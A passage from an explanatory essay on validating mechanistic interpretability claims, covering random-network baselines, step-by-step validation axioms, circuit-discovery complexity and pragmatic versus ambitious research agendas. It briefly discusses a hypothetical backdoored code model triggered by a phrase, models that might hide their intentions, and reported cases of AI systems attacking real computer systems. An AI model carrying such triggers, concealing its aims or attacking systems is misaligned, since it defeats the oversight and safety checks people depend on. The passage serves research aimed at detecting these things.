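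For people to extract the explanation, they must also be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this premise the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, given enough time and good tools. They regard the principle as essential to the field but present it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true.

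Even if all these premises hold, the result explains how the network works, not what it ought to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deliberately exclude explanations by purpose from mechanistic interpretability. By their definition, "the heart exists to pump blood" isn't a mechanistic explanation because it doesn't describe the causal steps.

They could reply that a successful network has captured a real regularity, and that its errors are departures from that regularity. This works well for a network that predicts protein shapes, because we can compare its predictions with real proteins, but the standard of correctness then comes from the proteins. For the one-layer adder, the reply doesn't favour ordinary addition over short-carry addition, which explains the network's success on 99 per cent of sums just as well.

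### One adder, several verdicts

To compare the candidates, imagine a network that a shop wants to use for totalling prices. Its developers train it on all 5,050 pairs of whole numbers, from zero upwards, whose sum is below 100. It gets all but a few right. Researchers find that it adds the units, sends a carry signal to the tens if necessary, and returns the last two digits of the result. Three of its answers are of interest:

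- For 58 + 37, it answers 85. Someone mistyped this answer in the training data, and a few neurons have memorised it. The carry signal is correct, but these neurons override it.
- For 46 + 27, it answers 63, although the training data correctly give 73. The carry signal is too weak, so later neurons treat the units as if they added up to less than 10.
- For 60 + 70, which is outside the training data, it answers 30.

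| Source of the standard | 58 + 37 → 85 | 46 + 27 → 63 | 60 + 70 → 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the digits | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Purpose: totalling prices | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Training data and objective | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
| Use of the carry signal | Signal correct | Signal wrong | Signal correct |
| Simplest rule that predicts nearly all answers | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
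| Interests of the person asking | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Depends on the question |
| Faithful account of the mechanism | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

The simplest rule in the fifth row is addition on a dial with 100 positions, which predicts both the 30 and nearly all the sums below 100. A complete account of the mechanism would also predict 85 and 63, but it would give us no reason to call them errors.

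Every candidate that settles whether 63 is an error implies that it is, because the purpose, the training data and the simplest rule all require a carry there. The candidates give conflicting results for 85 because the data differ from what the developers intended. The developers would correct the typing mistake in the data if they noticed it, so they evidently regard the data as a record of the task and not as its definition. For this network, then, its purpose is a better standard than its training score. The circuit also shows that the two errors have different causes. Fixing 63 requires strengthening the carry signal, whereas fixing 85 requires stopping the memorised answer from overriding that signal.

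The answer of 30 is different because nothing in the network has failed. The shop can't use it, but 30 would be correct if an identical copy of the network were used to track a dial. The answers 85 and 63 would still be mistakes in that copy.

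## Which checks narrow the choice of description, and when is one good enough?

Examining the inside of the shop's adder can't settle whether 30 is the right answer to 60 + 70. Experiments can still show that many accounts of how the network reaches 30 are false, and researchers have recently proposed several ways to do this. More than one description often remains, and whether that matters depends on what people want to do with the description.

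### Would a random network give the same result?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights, and a simple probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether a sentence was favourable.

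That network had learned nothing about films. The likely explanation is that random weights transform a sentence but preserve information about which words it contains, and a word like "awful" is a good clue to the reviewer's opinion.

Their remedy is to apply the same method to many copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

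A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer of the trained network could pass the usual threshold of 0.05 only by beating all 20. Every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none passed this test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

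Despite the sentiment result, BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew across the later layers, and 20 copies are too few to detect a small difference reliably. Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. In another experiment, the team kept the trained values that represent each input token and randomised only the layers after them, which tests what those layers add.

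This check would have exposed the alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained language models. But Méloux and colleagues call it "a very low bar", and two rival accounts of a trained network can both pass it.

### Does every step match?

A stricter check compares the proposed algorithm with the network at every stage. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) divides both into the same number of stages. Each stage needs one rule for reading the algorithm's value from the activations and another for turning a value back into activations. The paper then sets four requirements, which it calls axioms.

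| | Do the internal values agree? | Does the network's answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Apply the algorithm's step to the value read from the network's previous stage, and compare the result with the next stage | Replace that one step of the network with the algorithm's |
| All steps so far | Run the algorithm from the input, and compare its value with the network's at the same stage | Replace all those steps with the algorithm's |

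Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a stated distribution. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only final answers, so it doesn't directly test whether the intermediate values agree.

The second row matters because small errors can build up. Suppose an algorithm has 20 steps and each goes wrong on 5 per cent of inputs. If the errors all fall on different inputs, the algorithm goes wrong every time, even though each step looks good. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the original evidence for addition by rotation tested single steps but not whole runs. They report that all four axioms are satisfied by both the rotation account and their own account of a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. That network first works out the formula's clauses and then tries different combinations of true and false for its variables.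 There are at most five variables, and so at most 32 combinations.

These axioms would not rule out Alice's or Bob's account of the small XOR network, because both accounts satisfy all four without error. The axioms also don't limit how complicated the reading rules can be, so anyone who uses the axioms has to restrict those rules, just as users of causal abstraction have to restrict alignment maps.

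### Can we compare networks without naming an algorithm?

Sometimes we only need to know whether two networks work in the same way, for instance because we understand the smaller one and hope our explanation also applies to the larger one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* offers a test for this that doesn't require a description of either network.

Call the networks P and Q. The test makes a variant of P by altering components outside P's circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether P's activations are closer to the variant's or to Q's, judging closeness by how well a linear map can turn one set into the other. If P and Q use different algorithms, the variant should almost always be closer. If they use the same algorithm, either could be closer. The test repeats this comparison many times, making variants of both P and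 Q. The score is 1 if the variant is closer half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

The researchers first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each procedure. Four of the procedures sort the list and two count its members. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Networks with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so the test also detects broader similarities between procedures.

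On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had found the same division. If the result holds, researchers could learn how the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model does this task by studying the 160-million-weight version.

To make the variants, however, researchers must already know which components lie outside the circuit. If they have missed a backup head, altering it may change the algorithm they are trying to preserve. Even with a high score, if our account of the small model is wrong, it will be wrong about the large one too.

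### Do the tests catch wrong explanations?

We rarely know the right description of a trained network, so it is hard to tell whether a test of descriptions works. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tried more than 30 measures on ten systems with known explanations. The systems included a simulated gas, a model of predators and prey, a computer processor and a transformer whose weights come from a program. For each system, they also made explanations they knew to be wrong.

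They then planted six subtle faults that ordinary observation would miss or that appear only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of them. Only the team's own measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. It works as follows:

1. Choose values for one or more variables in the explanation.
2. Put the system into a state that matches those values.
3. On some trials, also disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.
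4. Compare what the explanation predicts with what the system does.

The third step tests whether the omitted parts matter. Without it, the measure missed two of the six faults, which is good evidence for disturbing whatever a circuit leaves out. However, the perfect score is limited evidence for the measure, because the same researchers designed both the measure and the faults.

They also worked out how much testing it takes to expose a wrong explanation. Their transformer ranks the items in a list, and the wrong explanation errs only when the first item is the smallest. With 15 different items in random order, that happens in one list out of 15. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, whatever the size of the network. In general, if an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of random tests, we need about 3/p tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing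 at least one error. An error that occurs once in 1,000 tests therefore takes about 3,000 tests to find.

CAE tests an explanation together with its alignment map, so an artificial map can still pass. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that testing omitted parts and intervening on several variables at once make it harder for such a map to pass. The only neural network they tested was a transformer that had not been trained, so we don't yet know how well CAE works on trained networks.

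### Which differences between descriptions are harmless?

Some descriptions differ only in their coordinates and shouldn't be counted as rivals. This often happens when a concept is spread over a block of several features. A second run of the same method may find the same block with its contents arranged differently.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that every causal abstraction built on the original blocks still holds if we recode each block reversibly without mixing it with other blocks. We can also rearrange the coordinates if we keep track of where they went. Any other reversible change breaks at least one of these abstractions, although it may preserve others.

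They illustrate the danger with two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 and each standing for its own concept. Suppose we replace them with

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂.

We lose no information in the new coordinates, but we need both of them to read the first concept, x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. To set x₁ to 0, we have to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁, so an intervention that used to write a fixed value now depends on the state of the network.

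This gives us a principled way to sort some of the earlier cases. Swapping 0 and 1 at a gate recodes a single block, so we can treat the two versions as one description. The translation between the two models of hierarchical equality combines D₁ with D₂, so those models remain different descriptions.

The theorem assumes that each block stands for one concept, that every intervention sets whole blocks, and that we update the list of which block goes with which concept. It also takes the blocks as given, so it doesn't determine which of two ways of dividing the same activations is right. In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues moved interventions between separately trained models, and the effects stayed approximately the same.

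### Why "minimal" and "only" are hard to prove

All these checks apply to descriptions someone has already found, but a claim that a circuit is minimal, or the only one, also covers circuits nobody has examined. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to establish such claims for networks made of ordinary neurons.

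They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's output when run alone, and minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. A minimal circuit isn't necessarily the smallest sufficient one in the network, since a smaller set of different neurons might also be sufficient. The table gives their results for circuits that only have to work on one known input.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
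| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | Intractable |
| Find a minimal circuit below a given size | Intractable |
| Find a minimal circuit of any size | Open |
| Count the sufficient circuits | Intractable |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Tractable |

"Intractable" here means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The problem remains intractable even if the network is shallow, or if a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable. Finding a circuit below a given size is harder still if it has to work on every possible input.

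A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient one that contains at least one neuron we know it can't do without. You can find one by deleting neurons until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. The other neurons left in the circuit may all be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, the automated search that deletes one connection at a time, often gives interesting results because it suits this easier problem.

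Removing parts one at a time doesn't show that a circuit is minimal either, because two parts that only cancel each other out can each seem necessary when removed alone.

A single rival description is enough to refute a claim of uniqueness, but failing to find one doesn't establish the claim, because the search may have been too weak. Méloux and colleagues could count the circuits in their XOR networks only because those networks were tiny.

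These results cover the worst case, and a particular trained network might be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. They also identify useful problems that are tractable. For example, if we suspect that a few neurons are backups for one another, we can remove every combination of them and check whether the network's answer stays the same. Ten neurons have only 1,023 combinations to test.

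### When do we need to choose?

We may not always be able to reduce the candidates to one, and we may not need to. In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues say that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. They ask researchers to state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. Each candidate can then be scored objectively, though several may tie. They recommend reporting the whole range of explanations that remain plausible, much as a medical trial reports a margin of error.

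This suggests that we need to choose between the remaining descriptions only if they would lead us to do different things. Alice and Bob predict the same output for every combination of 0s and 1s in the hidden neurons, so an engineer who wants to predict or control that small network can use either account. Likewise, it makes no difference to a locksmith whether a neuron computes AND on locked doors or OR on unlocked ones.

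To remove an ability from a network, we need to know about every path that can produce it, so finding one of several rival circuits isn't enough. Suppose a network can do a task through either path A or path B alone. Two researchers could each find one path and test it successfully. Both circuits would predict the network's answers, but disabling either one would leave the ability intact, much as GPT-2 small's backup heads make up for the loss of its name mover heads.

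The choice of description matters most when someone claims that a network does nothing beyond the described task. Suppose a language model writes safe computer code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. One description says that the model writes safe code, and another includes the exception. If no test prompt contains the phrase, both descriptions predict every test result, but we would release the model only if we believed the first. Patching between these prompts wouldn't reveal the exception, because a component that responds only to the phrase does the same thing in the clean and corrupted runs. Random testing would need about three billion prompts to have a good chance of finding an exception that affects one prompt in a billion.

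A good description of a model's tested behaviour is therefore almost no evidence that the model has no other function. To support the claim that it has none, we need a limit on what the parts left out of the description could do. Compact proofs provide such a limit for some very small networks, but nobody can yet provide one for a large language model.

So the pragmatic position is strongest where people can check a description by using it. If a method for steering a model stops working, they will find out and can look for a better one. The position is much weaker where the first sign of a mistake could be the harm they wanted to prevent.

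### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers at the leading AI companies disagree about how much understanding to aim for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works directly on problems that it considers important for making advanced AI go well and where interpretability has an advantage. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends testing ideas on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models.

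In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao argues that this would help most when we can't distinguish two hypotheses by observing a model's behaviour, for example when the model might be hiding its intentions. We could also learn why a safety method works, and so whether it is likely to keep working on future models.

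Gao also reports progress with a method that trains networks with few connections. It has produced circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as choosing the indirect object. These circuits pass a somewhat harder test, which replaces each value outside the circuit with its average over the whole training distribution rather than over examples of the task alone. But these are new networks trained to be easy to interpret, and Gao only conjectures that the method will extend to existing models. Gao also admits that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest existing measures.

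A commenter on Gao's essay objects that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. Backup and negative heads make this hard in practice, and the commenter doubts that less complete understanding still counts as ambitious. This is a fair reason to doubt that anyone will reach full understanding. But it doesn't undermine Gao's argument that some decisions depend on telling hypotheses apart. For those decisions, a description that rules out more hypotheses is worth having even if it is incomplete.

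On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read a model's text may miss problems. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other systems have behaved in unwanted ways, including attacking real computer systems.

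A monitor can use any signal that reliably gives warning, even if several descriptions of the signal fit. But someone investigating the cause of an incident has to distinguish between those descriptions, because they may require different repairs, as the answers 85 and 63 did in the shop's adder.

### What a circuit claim should state

Readers can judge whether a circuit description is good enough for their purpose only if the researchers report the following:

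1. The behaviour, the inputs they tested, and where their standard of correctness comes from.
2. The units they used, the values they substituted, and how complicated an alignment map they allowed.
3. The score on new inputs, next to the score that the same method gets on random networks.
4. What happened when they disturbed the parts that the description leaves out.
5. How they searched for rival descriptions, and which ones they couldn't exclude.
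6. What they think the description is good for, and how rare an error their tests could have caught.

Part of such a claim about the indirect-object circuit might read as follows. On sentences from the original templates, with the MLP layers left running, these 26 attention heads keep most of GPT-2 small's preference for the recipient's name, which is the correct one according to English usage. When run alone, the heads don't reliably predict the model's behaviour on sentences where both names repeat. The tests don't show that the circuit is minimal, or that no other set of heads could do the same job.
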